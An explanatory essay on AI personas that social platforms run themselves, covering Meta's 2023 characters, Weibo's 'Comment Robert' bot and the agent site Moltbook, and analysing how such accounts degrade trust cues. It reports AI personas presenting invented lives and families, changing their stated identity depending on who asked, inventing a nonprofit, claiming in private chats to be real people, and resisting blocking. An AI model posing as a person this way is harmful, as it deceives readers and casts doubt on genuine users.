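# AI users run by social platforms, and what they do to signs of sincerity, popularity and consensus

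## AI accounts run by the platform itself

Some social media companies use AI models to write for accounts they run on their own services. A few of these accounts have been given a face, a family and a job, and have appeared in the same feeds and comment threads as friends, strangers and celebrities. The best-known examples are characters that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, introduced in September 2023 and deleted by January 2025. Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging service, launched a commenting bot in December 2023.

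People on social media can check very little about one another, so they rely on trust signals, which are observable cues from which they infer what they cannot check. A story about raising two children suggests that the writer has experience as a parent. A high count of likes suggests popularity, and a thread full of agreeing replies suggests that a view is widespread. An AI account can produce all of these cues with no person behind them. The usual remedy for fake accounts is to report them to the company that runs the site, but this is of little use when the same company runs the account.

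### What counts as a platform-operated persona

A synthetic persona is an account or character with its own name, profile and manner, whose words come from an AI model. It is a platform-operated persona if it meets three conditions. The platform's company creates and runs it. It appears among human accounts, so people come across it while reading what other people write. It presents a personal identity, such as a life story, a family or a set of tastes, which invites readers to judge it as they would a person.

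Public debate often confuses these accounts with third-party bots and AI influencers. A third-party bot is an automated account run by someone other than the platform, with or without the platform's permission. To create an AI influencer, a brand or agency invents a good-looking young person, generates the pictures and runs the profile. Both can look exactly like a persona run by the platform, but the platform is free to police them as it would any other customer.

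Characters that users make with the platform's tools are harder to classify. In Meta's AI Studio, which opened to users in the United States in July 2024 according to The Decoder, the user decides who the character is and Meta's model supplies the words, so responsibility is split between them. A plain assistant belongs wholly to the company but is not presented as having a personal life. One example is Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how users name it themselves and have it plan trips or book tickets. They do not come across it in a comment thread and mistake it for a person.

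Personal identity comes in degrees, and some real accounts sit awkwardly near the line.

### Meta's characters, 2023 to 2025

In a Facebook post in February 2023, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new product group that would, over the longer term, develop "A.I. personas that can help people in a variety of ways" (Fortune, 2023). Meta introduced the personas that September at Connect, its annual conference. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) presented an assistant named Meta AI and, separately, 28 characters "with unique backstories". Half of the characters had the faces of celebrities. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, Tom Brady as Bru and Snoop Dogg as a Dungeon Master. The others, who did not have famous faces, included Jane Austen, an alien named Alvin, a dating coach named Carter, a grandfather named Brian and a mother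 named Liv.

All 28 of Meta's AI characters had public profiles on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2023) wrote in its list of the characters that it managed the profiles and their pictures, that AI-generated images would carry a watermark and the tag #ImaginedWithAI, and that its AI generated the replies to direct messages. The profiles were also labeled "AI managed by Meta". Sherwood News' *Meta’s fake AI users are here and they’re giving everybody the creeps* (2025) quotes the pop-up behind that label, "Content posted may be generated by both humans and AI tools." Readers therefore could not tell whether a model or a Meta employee had written a given post.

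Liv's Instagram profile described Liv as a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Posts on the account described Liv helping to plan a school winter dance and leading a coat drive. Neither event took place, and both posts carried the #ImaginedWithAI tag. But Sherwood News found a December 2023 video of two children walking into school, posted with proud words from their mother and the hashtag #Authenticity. Nothing on that post indicated that AI was involved, so people who saw it without opening the profile were not told.

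Users almost universally ignored Meta's AI characters, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. Meta deleted many of them, and the rest posted nothing after April 2024, although people could still chat with them.

Meta's AI accounts might have faded away unnoticed if Connor Hayes, the company's vice-president of product for generative AI, had not talked to the Financial Times. Hayes said that Meta expected AIs to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". They would have bios and profile pictures and post their own content. *Meta wants AI users — but maybe not like this* (Nover, 2025) dates his remarks to 27 December 2024. Readers went looking for these accounts and found Liv and Brian.

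Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, asked Liv about its makers, and it replied that none of them was Black. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) reports that the same account, which it calls "Liz", had presented itself as Italian American to a white friend of Attiah's. Brian admitted to a CNN reporter that its biography was invented and accused Meta of emotional manipulation for profit.

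These exchanges circulated as confessions, but they are weak evidence about Meta. A chatbot has no reliable knowledge of who built it or why, and it tends to go along with what a question implies. Brian's replies also credited a New York nonprofit that, as Nover notes, does not exist. The exchanges are much better evidence that a persona's life story could change depending on who was asking.

Meta then deleted the remaining accounts. A spokesperson told Engadget that the accounts came from a 2023 test and had been managed by humans, and that Meta was removing them because a bug had prevented people from blocking them (*Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*).

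Meta's AI accounts were more than fifteen months old when the outcry came in January 2025, and they had been silent for most of a year. The episode is often wrongly described as a New Year launch that Meta reversed within days under criticism. Hayes was describing a longer-term vision, which 404 Media read as resting largely on characters that users would make for themselves. The episode is decent evidence that people found Meta's characters dull and that many were angry when they learned of them. It is poor evidence about how people would receive a better-made persona, because the public was reacting to old, inactive accounts rather than a new launch.

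### Moltbook, where people posed as machines

A year later the same confusion arose in reverse on Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. Moltbook was a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. People set up agents with software named OpenClaw and directed them to join. Humans could read the site but were not supposed to write on it. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) quotes the rule as "Humans welcome to observe".

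The most alarming post of Moltbook's first days seemed to show an AI agent urging others to develop a secret language that humans could not read, but a person had written it. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) reports that the site had left its database effectively unsecured, so anyone with basic technical knowledge could post under an agent's credentials. Readers mistook a prankster for a machine, and the thrill of the post depended on that mistake. The worry on Instagram was the reverse, that a reader might mistake a machine for a mother. In both cases, readers relied on the platform to tell them who was speaking.

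The site's numbers had a similar weakness. Hyde reports 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, a figure that came from Moltbook's own counter. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site and found about 185,000 active agents. The two figures measure different things, since an account can register and never post, but anyone who read the counter as the number of active agents would have overestimated it by a factor of about eight.

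Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. The Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quoted the company on "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Meta did not say whether it would use the acquisition to develop AI personas on Facebook or Instagram.

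### What exists in December 2026

Meta's public AI profiles from 2023 are gone, and coverage of its 2026 launches describes assistants and user-made characters but no new cast of invented people. Adults can still use the user-made characters. In January 2026, Meta said it was pausing teenagers' access worldwide while it built a version for them (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*).

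Meta's closest current equivalent to a platform-operated persona is the @meta.ai account on Threads, its text-based network. Meta began testing it in the public feed in May 2026 in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. By late July, according to The Next Web (2026), the account was posting its own content in those countries as well as answering people who tagged it. Meta runs the account and it appears among human accounts, but it uses the name of Meta's assistant and claims no children or home town, so it is an assistant rather than a persona.

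Weibo's bot is the stronger example. Its Chinese name, 评论罗伯特, translates as "Comment Robert", a pun on "robot", and it comments on users' posts without being asked. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the account had over 1.7 million followers by June 2025 and openly declares that it is artificial. This was less obvious at first. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) reports that some early recipients wondered why a verified opinion leader with a large following had noticed them, until local media identified the account as a chatbot. Robert has little personal identity beyond a name and a cheeky manner, but it has claimed a personal history. Under one user's post about a team leader who had died, it replied that its own family and colleagues were in heaven too. On balance, the bot meets all three conditions,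 but only just.

Reliable figures on Robert end in 2025, and later evidence from Weibo is less clear. An article of 3 November 2026, TMTPost's *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了* (roughly, "To find a living person in the comments, humans declare war on AI"), opens with the comedian Pang Bo, who on 30 October found a hard-to-find Weibo setting for dealing with an AI account that had long pestered him. The article's subheading suggests that a stranger who trades insults with you for fifty replies may be an AI that the platform deploys to provoke you. The setting does not prove this suspicion, but the article shows that some Chinese users now take the possibility seriously.

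### Why platforms want them

Meta first publicly justified its AI characters as entertainment. In its 2023 announcement, it promised AIs with "more personality, opinions, and interests" than a question-answering tool. In its write-up of the conference, Meta (2023) added that no single super-intelligent AI would serve everyone, and that people would want different AIs for finding information, playing games or getting work done. The entertainment argument is a good one, because readers have always enjoyed invented people and a novel with a fictional narrator deceives nobody. An interactive character with a clear label could be a new kind of fiction. The argument works well for Alvin the alien and Jane Austen, but less well for Liv, whose posts took the form of an ordinary parent's updates and appeared among real ones.

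Companionship was the second theme. Meta wanted conversation with the characters to "feel like talking to familiar people" and billed Billie as a "ride-or-die companion". Plenty of people have nobody to talk to at two in the morning, and an account that always answers, patiently and at no charge, may be worth something to them even if they know what it is. (In private chats, some Meta personas have gone further and claimed to be real people.)

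Weibo's reason was more practical and probably the most serious. In January 2024 it said it hoped to improve the posting experience of ordinary users and make them more active. Someone who posts and gets no answer has little reason to post again, and a network where few people post has little to offer anyone else. New networks face this problem from their first day, and some dating and messaging services have responded by inventing users. Established networks face it among their many users with hardly any followers. By this reasoning, a cheerful comment from a bot gives these users a reply and costs the platform almost nothing.

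Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov tested that claim in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, using over 106,000 Weibo posts by 64,000 users from January 2024 and a randomised online experiment with 348 active users. *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports that posts the bot commented on drew 23% more comments and 11% more likes, and that much of the extra discussion was between humans. The people who wrote those posts did not become more active afterwards.

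The bot livened up individual threads but didn't achieve Weibo's stated purpose for it. It also tended to favour less active users, although more active ones gained more from its attention. Gies Business (2025), the business school where Gao works, adds that posts did about equally well whether the first comment came from a human or the bot, which suggests that the benefit comes from having any first comment. The data cover people's first encounters with the bot, in its second month, so some of the effect may have been novelty.

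Chen and colleagues analysed 3,946 exchanges with the bot Robert that users had submitted to the "Robert Victims Alliance", a community that collects its replies. They read a sample of about 820 posts closely and used software to sort the full set by topic and score its tone. They found warmth and humour alongside politely worded hostility, and judged that Robert often fell short of what users needed emotionally. People submit the exchanges that struck them, so the collection surely overstates how often Robert is charming or cruel.

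### Operator and referee

Anyone who runs a bot on someone else's platform is subject to that platform's rules. The platform can label the account, rank its posts lower in the feed, correct its follower count or delete it. A company that runs AI personas on its own platform holds the same powers over accounts in which it has a commercial interest.

Labels are the clearest example. *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without the label. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* adds that the new label will also appear beside individual posts that have no AI label of their own. This rule is sensible and would have covered Liv's unmarked school video. But in 2023,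 the company that decided how to label Liv's posts would also have had to notice the missing label.

The company also decides what people see, so it can assign its own AI accounts a place in the feed that an outside operator would have to win or buy. Hayes told Engadget in an earlier interview that feeds would probably come to mix human posts with ones that are "entirely machine generated".

Blocking is most people's last defence against an account they dislike, but it has not fully worked on some AI accounts run by platforms. Users could not block Liv, which Meta attributed to a bug. Users cannot block @meta.ai on Threads either; they can mute its replies or mark a post "not interested", but its posts keep appearing. Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* reports that the complaint topped Threads' trending list, with more than a million posts. On Weibo,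 Global Voices reports complaints that Robert could still comment on the posts of people who had blocked it, and that blocking only stopped the notifications. Three cases at two companies don't establish a general practice, and at least one may have been an honest mistake, but outside bot operators cannot exempt their accounts from blocking in any of these ways.

Counts and records are harder to discuss because outsiders see so little of them. The platform calculates the follower and like totals it displays, and it holds the login and posting data that would reveal a hidden operator. The reporting on Liv and Robert does not accuse Meta or Weibo of doctoring a count, but outsiders could not easily have found out if either had. Researchers have the same problem. *A large scale dataset of interactions between Weibo users* (2025) collects 557,645 interactions between Robert and 304,400 people,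 found by looking for posts that mention the account by name. This method would not work for an undisclosed persona, because researchers would not know which name to look for. On Moltbook, a security hole revealed who was really posting.

A platform that both runs AI accounts and polices bots can reliably disclose its own accounts because it knows which ones they are. With other people's accounts it has to guess, and it will miss some bots and flag some people by mistake. It can label its own personas when it creates them, keep the label on every post and leave them out of any total that is supposed to count people. Poor disclosure of these personas is therefore a choice or an oversight, and the difficulty of detecting bots does not excuse it.

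### Six accounts, sorted

The invented accounts below differ in who runs them and in what a reader can learn from the page. The second would be the hardest to detect in real life, because only the site's owner knows it isn't an ordinary member.

| Account | Who runs it | What readers learn | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retired gardener on a photo app, with grandchildren and an allotment | The app's owner | The profile and every post carry an AI label | Platform-operated persona, disclosed |
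| A chatty regular on a small hobby forum who welcomes each newcomer | The forum's owner | Nothing | Platform-operated persona, undisclosed |
| A sarcastic travel guide built with the app's character tool | A user, on the platform's model | The chat window identifies it as AI | User-made character |
| A 24-year-old model who wears only one label's coats | A clothing brand | The brand has added the platform's AI label | AI influencer |
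| A "local father" who praises a council candidate every day | A political contractor | Nothing | Third-party bot |
| An account with the assistant's name that answers when tagged and posts trivia | The platform | The name and profile identify it as an AI assistant | Plain assistant |

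## How a cue earns trust and how it loses its value

Someone who posts about losing a row of beans to a late frost has probably grown beans, because people who have never gardened rarely make up such details. Signalling theory, which grew out of economics and biology in the 1970s, explains when such inferences work. A cue carries information if people who have the quality it suggests can produce it more easily than people who lack it. It carries no information if everyone can produce it equally easily and has the same reason to.

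### Why cost matters

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models this for employers, who must set a wage before they know how good a worker is. In Spence's example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Getting y units of education takes money, time and effort worth y to the first group, but only y/2 to the second. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying, so they don't study. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The employer then finds that the educated applicants are more productive and keeps paying them more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result.

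In this example, education sorts applicants only because it costs the less productive group more. It doesn't make anyone more productive. If a machine halved that group's cost, they too would keep 1.25 by studying. Everyone would then study, and a diploma would no longer separate the groups.

An AI model has a similar effect on personal stories. A gardener who has lost beans to frost can describe it in two minutes, but someone inventing the story has to look up when beans are planted out, what frost does to the leaves and how gardeners talk about it, which most people wouldn't bother to do. A model can write the story in seconds, even if no such gardener exists.

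Spence used "signal" for things that applicants can change, such as education, and "index" for fixed, visible facts such as race and sex. Very little stays fixed and visible online. For example, Meta assigned a race to Liv, one of its AI users, and made her a mother of two in one line of profile text.

### Assessment signals and conventional signals

Judith Donath, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, applied the theory to life online and sorted cues by what makes them reliable. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) defines an assessment signal as one that a person can produce only by having the quality it indicates, as lifting a 500-pound weight requires strength. *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* describes an online example from Usenet, an early network of discussion boards. One Usenet group, alt.hackers, required a moderator's approval for every post but had no moderator.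 People had to work out how to get round the system to post, so every post that appeared was evidence of some skill at hacking.

A conventional signal gets its meaning from custom. The age on a social media profile is one example, since 24 is as easy to type as 62. Laws, manners and the fear of embarrassment keep conventional signals roughly honest. Donath compares them to a car siren, which anyone can buy but which gets an unauthorized driver into trouble. On a social network, a person's friends will see the profile and may laugh at a false age.

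Such penalties only deter people with something to lose. Donath observed on Usenet that a student or employee who misbehaved from an institutional account risked a degree or a job, while the customer of a commercial provider risked only the account. A platform-operated persona has even less at stake. If it claims to have children, it has no old friends who know otherwise, and the company that would normally punish the lie runs the account.

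New technology can also turn an assessment signal into a conventional one. Members of a Usenet bodybuilding group were tired of boasts, so one of them posted a photograph of himself as proof. Donath counted the photograph as an assessment signal, and it was a good one at the time. Anyone with an image generator can now produce a comparable picture without doing any bodybuilding. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, makes the same point about courts, banks and newsrooms, whose procedures depend on certain proofs being hard to fabricate.

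### Putting a number on a cue

The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the quality who show the cue divided by the share of people without the quality who show it. If the ratio is 1, the cue is no evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more confident a reader who sees the cue should become that the person has the quality.

Suppose that 100 people on a gardening forum answer a question about a new tomato variety, but only 20 of them have grown it. Twelve of those 20 (60%) give a vivid first-person account, and 4 of the other 80 (5%) make one up. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. Of the 16 vivid accounts, 12 are genuine, so the chance that any one of them is genuine is 75%, compared with 20% without the cue.

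Now the forum's owner adds 20 personas, each of which always gives a vivid account. That makes 36 vivid accounts, still only 12 of them genuine, so the chance that a vivid account is genuine falls to 33%. Of the 100 posts by authors who have never grown the tomato, 24 are now vivid, so the likelihood ratio has dropped from 12 to 2.5, even though the growers have not changed what they post.

The table adds different numbers of personas to the same 100 posts.

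| Personas added | Vivid accounts | Share that are genuine | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 75% | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 36 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 110 | 126 | 10% | 1 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any cue that human liars seldom fake. The first few personas reduce the cue's reliability most. Adding eight of them to 100 human posts turns a fairly reliable cue into one that is right about half the time. With 110, the cue no longer helps readers judge a post, and with more than that, a vivid story would count as evidence against its author.

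### Who notices the label

If all 20 personas carry a label and a reader notices every one, the reader loses a little time setting them aside and is back to 16 vivid accounts, 12 of them genuine. A reader who misses every label and doesn't know that personas are present still gives each vivid account a 75% chance of being genuine, and so expects 27 of the 36 to be genuine when only 12 are. Most people would fall somewhere in between. Someone who spots 15 of the 20 labels is left with 21 vivid accounts, of which 57% are genuine.

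How often people miss an AI label depends on where they see it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 97.8% of people who saw a label before a one-to-one chat recalled it afterwards. But 29.5% of those who saw no label also recalled one, so some of that recall was probably guesswork. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of news reading, dropped 6 of its 40 participants because they overlooked the disclosure at least once. The participants worked or studied at a research institute and knew their eye movements were being recorded, so people scrolling through a feed probably miss labels more often.

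Labels also affect how people read unlabelled posts. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images. For some participants, three of those six were labelled. The labels reduced belief that the events shown in the labelled images had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and increased belief in the unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 respondents, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

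On the gardening forum, readers can reasonably trust unlabelled posts a little more if the owner labels every persona and there are no other bots. But if a seed company also runs unlabelled bots there, the owner's labels make those bots slightly more convincing.

### Misled readers and discounted people

Personas can do harm in two ways, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. The first is that a reader who doesn't know about them may be misled. On the forum, such a reader places 75% trust in a kind of post that deserves 33%, and might buy the wrong seeds. The stakes are higher if the question is about a drug or a lender.

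A reader who knows that personas are present but can't identify them correctly lowers their trust in every vivid account to 33%. But 12 of those accounts come from people who grew the tomato and took the trouble to describe it, and the reader now doubts them too. This is spillover, the loss of trust that real users suffer because others know or suspect that synthetic personas are present.

Spillover can go further than a discount, because readers often have to decide whether to believe a post or not. Before the personas arrive, a reader who believes vivid accounts and nothing else judges 88 of the 100 posts correctly. Afterwards the same rule gets 88 of 120 right, or 73%. A reader who assumes that nobody has grown the tomato gets 100 of 120 right, or 83%. A vivid account is still better evidence than a vague one, but it no longer justifies belief on its own, and a reader who simply wants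 to be right most often should believe nobody. (Someone who would hate to miss good advice might reasonably decide otherwise.)

This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the owner announces on the front page that the forum has 20 AI members, written as fictional characters, but doesn't mark their posts. The announcement is true and doesn't mislead anyone who reads it, but readers still can't tell which members are growers. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) allows for cases like this by treating the distortion of who is speaking as separate from whether anyone hides it. Under its scheme, openness usually makes the activity less manipulative, but the distortion can persist.

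Spillover can happen without any personas. If a false rumour convinces readers that 20 of the accounts are machines, they will give a vivid post a 33% chance of being genuine, when 75% of vivid posts are. A general warning that "some accounts here may be AI" therefore has a drawback, because it protects readers from being too trusting by making them more suspicious of everyone. Marking the individual AI accounts reduces both misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion.

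Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed about 1.2 million checks that members of the public ran between September 2020 and June 2023 on Botometer, a free tool that estimates whether a Twitter account is automated. The accounts they checked were mostly established. Their median age was nearly four years, about twice that of a general sample, and their median follower count was 591, compared with 154 in the general sample. Brand-new accounts, which many people think of as typical bots, were under-represented.

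Suspicion was more accurate when several people shared it. Elmas looked at accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day and found that Twitter had since suspended 22% of them, compared with about 13% of all checked accounts. Among these heavily checked accounts, those that often argued in replies looked least like bots, which suggests that when many people check a combative opponent, they are often checking a person. However, a check shows curiosity rather than disbelief, and the tool makes mistakes. The logs also end before cheap AI personas were common. They show that ordinary users attract plenty of suspicion, but not how it harms them.

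In the 1990s, Donath saw that regulars in Usenet groups that had suffered from trolls, people who posed as sincere members to start fights, began rejecting naive questions as bait. Newcomers who asked honest questions could face angry accusations. Experiments have since found a similar penalty for profiles that readers suspect are AI-written.

### Were the cues worth anything to begin with?

A sceptic might reply that AI personas do little new damage, because strangers on the internet have always lied and sensible readers never gave their stories much weight.

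The arithmetic partly supports the sceptic. Suppose that 30% of the forum members who had never grown the tomato already made up vivid accounts, instead of 5%. Then only 12 of 36 vivid accounts, or 33%, would be genuine before any personas arrived. Adding 20 personas would lower that to 12 of 56, or 21%, a loss of 12 percentage points compared with 42 in the more honest forum. Communities where people mostly tell the truth therefore have more to lose from personas than those where invention is already common.

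A cue can be easy to fake and still be informative if faking it is tedious enough to put most people off. The best evidence comes from a study of job applications, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which looked at proposals that freelancers wrote for particular jobs on a large online marketplace. Anybody could write one, and writing one didn't prove ability the way lifting a weight proves strength. Even so, Galdin and Silbert found that before language models spread, a proposal tailored to the job signalled ability, much as education does in Spence's model.

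The objection also fails to account for how readers combine cues. Any single cue was weak, as the sceptic says, but readers rarely had to rely on just one. Three unrelated cues with a likelihood ratio of only 2 each have a joint ratio of 8, which on the original forum would raise the chance that a poster had grown the tomato from 20% to 67%. A human liar has to fake each cue separately and may slip up. With a persona, one model can write the story, the profile and a year of consistent replies, so cues that used to be separate checks now come from the same source.

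### Erosion, or a move to better cues

Readers may also adapt. If personal stories become easy to produce, readers can rely on other cues, and they may even end up better informed. A survey that found falling trust in personal stories would not show whether this was happening, since that trust would fall whether or not readers had turned to other cues.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) shows such a change most clearly. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, the marketplace that Galdin and Silbert also studied, gave members on certain paid plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. As with a persona run by a platform, the site's operator supplied the machine-written text and didn't label it.

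Cui and colleagues followed more than five million applications over eight months. The marketplace's tool wrote about 17% of the cover letters. After its launch, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that applicants wrote without the tool, which looks like spillover in a market where people's income was at stake. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than inexperienced ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the marketplace's tool may not have caused the whole decline.

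Employers then moved to another cue, the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews there. The correlation between this score and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, although they call this result preliminary. The market seems to have adapted rather than collapsed. Capable newcomers are the most likely to have lost out, because they could once stand out with a careful letter and had no reputation score to rely on instead.

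Readers on a social platform would find it harder to adapt in the same way. A reputation score on Freelancer.com comes from paid work, which is slow and expensive to fake. The nearest equivalents on a social network are an account's age, history and friends, and a company can give its personas old accounts and long histories if it is willing to wait. Readers also can't rely much on popularity if engagement can be manufactured, or on agreement if many voices have one source. Evidence from outside the platform, such as having met the person, is much stronger, but readers rarely have it for strangers.

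Checking also takes time, so better cues only help if people have time to use them. Donath takes an example from biology. A female frog judges a mate by his call, and the longer she listens, the more likely a snake is to eat her. Where there are many snakes, females settle for shorter and less reliable calls. A reader deciding whether to trust a tomato review will not spend twenty minutes on the reviewer's history, even if the answer is there.

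To show that a cue had lost value, researchers would need to find that readers judged less accurately, or had to work harder to judge as accurately as before. Another sign would be honest newcomers getting fewer replies after personas arrived than similar newcomers got before. Only the platform could run that comparison, unless every persona carried a label.

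## Whether a persona can be sincere

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a personal story counts as evidence. But a gardener who writes "I lost my beans to the frost" is also vouching for the story, and readers would feel wronged if they learned that the gardener had made it up. Philosophers of language have a well-developed theory of this vouching, which helps explain what is wrong, if anything, when an AI user posts about children it doesn't have.

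### What sincerity requires

Speech-act theory, which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the mid-twentieth century, starts from the fact that people do things by speaking, such as promising, apologising, warning and asserting. Austin distinguished two ways these acts can go wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives examples of both. A stranger who walks up to a ship and "names" it has not named it, because they lack the authority to do so. Austin called this a misfire. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of going has still made a promise, but an insincere one, which Austin called an abuse.

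A speech act is sincere only if the speaker is in the state of mind that the act expresses. An assertion expresses belief, an apology expresses regret and a promise expresses an intention. John Searle includes this condition in his rules for assertion in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). Under his rules, people who assert something commit themselves to its truth and to believing it. They must also be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obvious to everyone present.

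A claim can be false without being insincere. A gardener who misremembers an April frost as a May one says something false but believes it. A seed seller who thinks a variety is worthless and praises it anyway is insincere, even if the variety turns out to be excellent.

Searle argues that novelists aren't insincere when they write things they don't believe, because they are only pretending to assert them. In his example, Iris Murdoch opens a novel with a lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden in 1916, though she doesn't believe that he existed. Searle distinguishes pretending in order to deceive, like impersonating President Nixon to get past the Secret Service, from pretending as a performance, like playing Nixon in charades. Novelists pretend in the second way, and the conventions of fiction suspend the commitments that their sentences would normally bring.

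Searle adds that the author's intention, not the wording, makes a text fiction, since a novelist and a reporter could write the same sentence. On a social network, an invented parent's post about the school run can match a real parent's word for word, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone which parent is real.

Whether a persona can be sincere depends partly on what it says. "I love this photo" expresses a feeling, so it is sincere only if something has that feeling, and philosophers disagree about whether AI models have any. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) argues that it would be too hasty to dismiss all model behavior as evidence on this question. "I have two children" would be false even if the model sincerely believed it, so the case against such posts doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs or feelings.

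The company that runs the persona can be insincere even if the model asserts nothing. The model may be like a person who says "I promise" in their sleep and so promises nothing, but the company chose the life story, publishes the posts, and knows that the children don't exist.

### The testimony argument

The objection to personas that report human experiences runs as follows.

1. On a network made up mostly of people, readers take a first-person report of an experience as testimony.
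2. A persona has not had the human life that it reports.
3. Readers who take its report as testimony therefore come to believe, falsely, that someone lived through the experience.
4. So the report misleads readers unless they take it as fiction.

To testify is to assert something as a witness. A parent who writes that a school was kind to their child is testifying, and readers have reason to believe them because they were there. If there is no child, readers lose that reason even if the school is kind, and a fact-checker who looked only at the school would find nothing wrong with the post.

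The conclusion is about what readers come to believe, not what anyone intended, so it doesn't show that the company lied. It also depends heavily on the exception for fiction. The table applies the argument to four kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Do readers take the report as testimony? | Did anyone have the experience? | Does the report mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Watson, narrator of the Sherlock Holmes stories | No | No | No |
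| A cartoon bear on a honey jar that "eats it every morning" | No | No | No |
| A labelled persona that posts about its two children | Yes, if they miss or misread the label | No | Yes, for those readers |
| A patient's post about an illness, ghost-written by a friend or an AI model | Yes | Yes, the patient | Not about the illness |

Fiction usually has serious claims mixed into it. Searle's test for separating the two is to ask what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in writing about a Watson who never lived, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, because those places are real. Similarly, nobody minds that the bear on the honey jar doesn't eat, but the honey company is responsible for whether "no added sugar" on the same jar is true.

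A labelled persona might be presented as a mother who recommends a real school or medicine. Readers may learn from the label that the mother is invented, but they still can't tell whether her praise is invented too.

Readers can also notice a label and misread it. "AI" beside a name might mean that a real person retouched a photograph. On the profile of Liv, a mother of two invented by Meta, the notice behind the label mentioned both humans and AI tools. That notice could also have described a real mother who used an image generator.

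The ghost-written post can be sincere because the patient can read the draft, agree with it and stand by it. The case for sincerity weakens as the person does less. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight imagined uses of AI "clones" that imitate a real user. One clone would keep up its owner's social life by liking and answering friends' posts. Participants thought the clones would be convenient, but would also threaten their own authenticity and make them more sceptical of others. If a clone writes "so happy for you", its owner may not have heard the news, let alone felt happy about it.

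An AI character can also pass on other people's experiences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ConSearcher*, built a search tool that creates simulated members of an online community from real members' posts and comments. Someone planning a trip to Japan might get advice from a simulated anime filmmaker. In a test with 27 people, the tool led to better results than two simpler ones. Its answers draw on real testimony, but it combines comments from several people, so perhaps no single traveller took the trip that a simulated one describes. Its users also knew they were asking simulated members, whereas someone scrolling through a feed hasn't chosen to consult them.

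### Counterfeit people, or characters in a play

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett wanted to outlaw both making and distributing AI systems that pass for people, as the law does with counterfeit money. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

Dennett's argument rests on the intentional stance, a habit of mind he had studied for decades. People make sense of one another by assuming beliefs and desires, and they do the same with almost anything that talks sensibly. He thought even experts could hardly resist this. Whoever controls a convincing counterfeit person can therefore exploit people's fears and affections on a large scale. Some people will be misled, and others will stop paying attention to anyone. Dennett thought both outcomes threatened democracy, which needs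 informed and engaged citizens. The comparison with money is apt because a forged banknote harms the shopkeeper who accepts it and also gives everyone a reason to doubt genuine notes, just as spillover gives people a reason to doubt genuine users.

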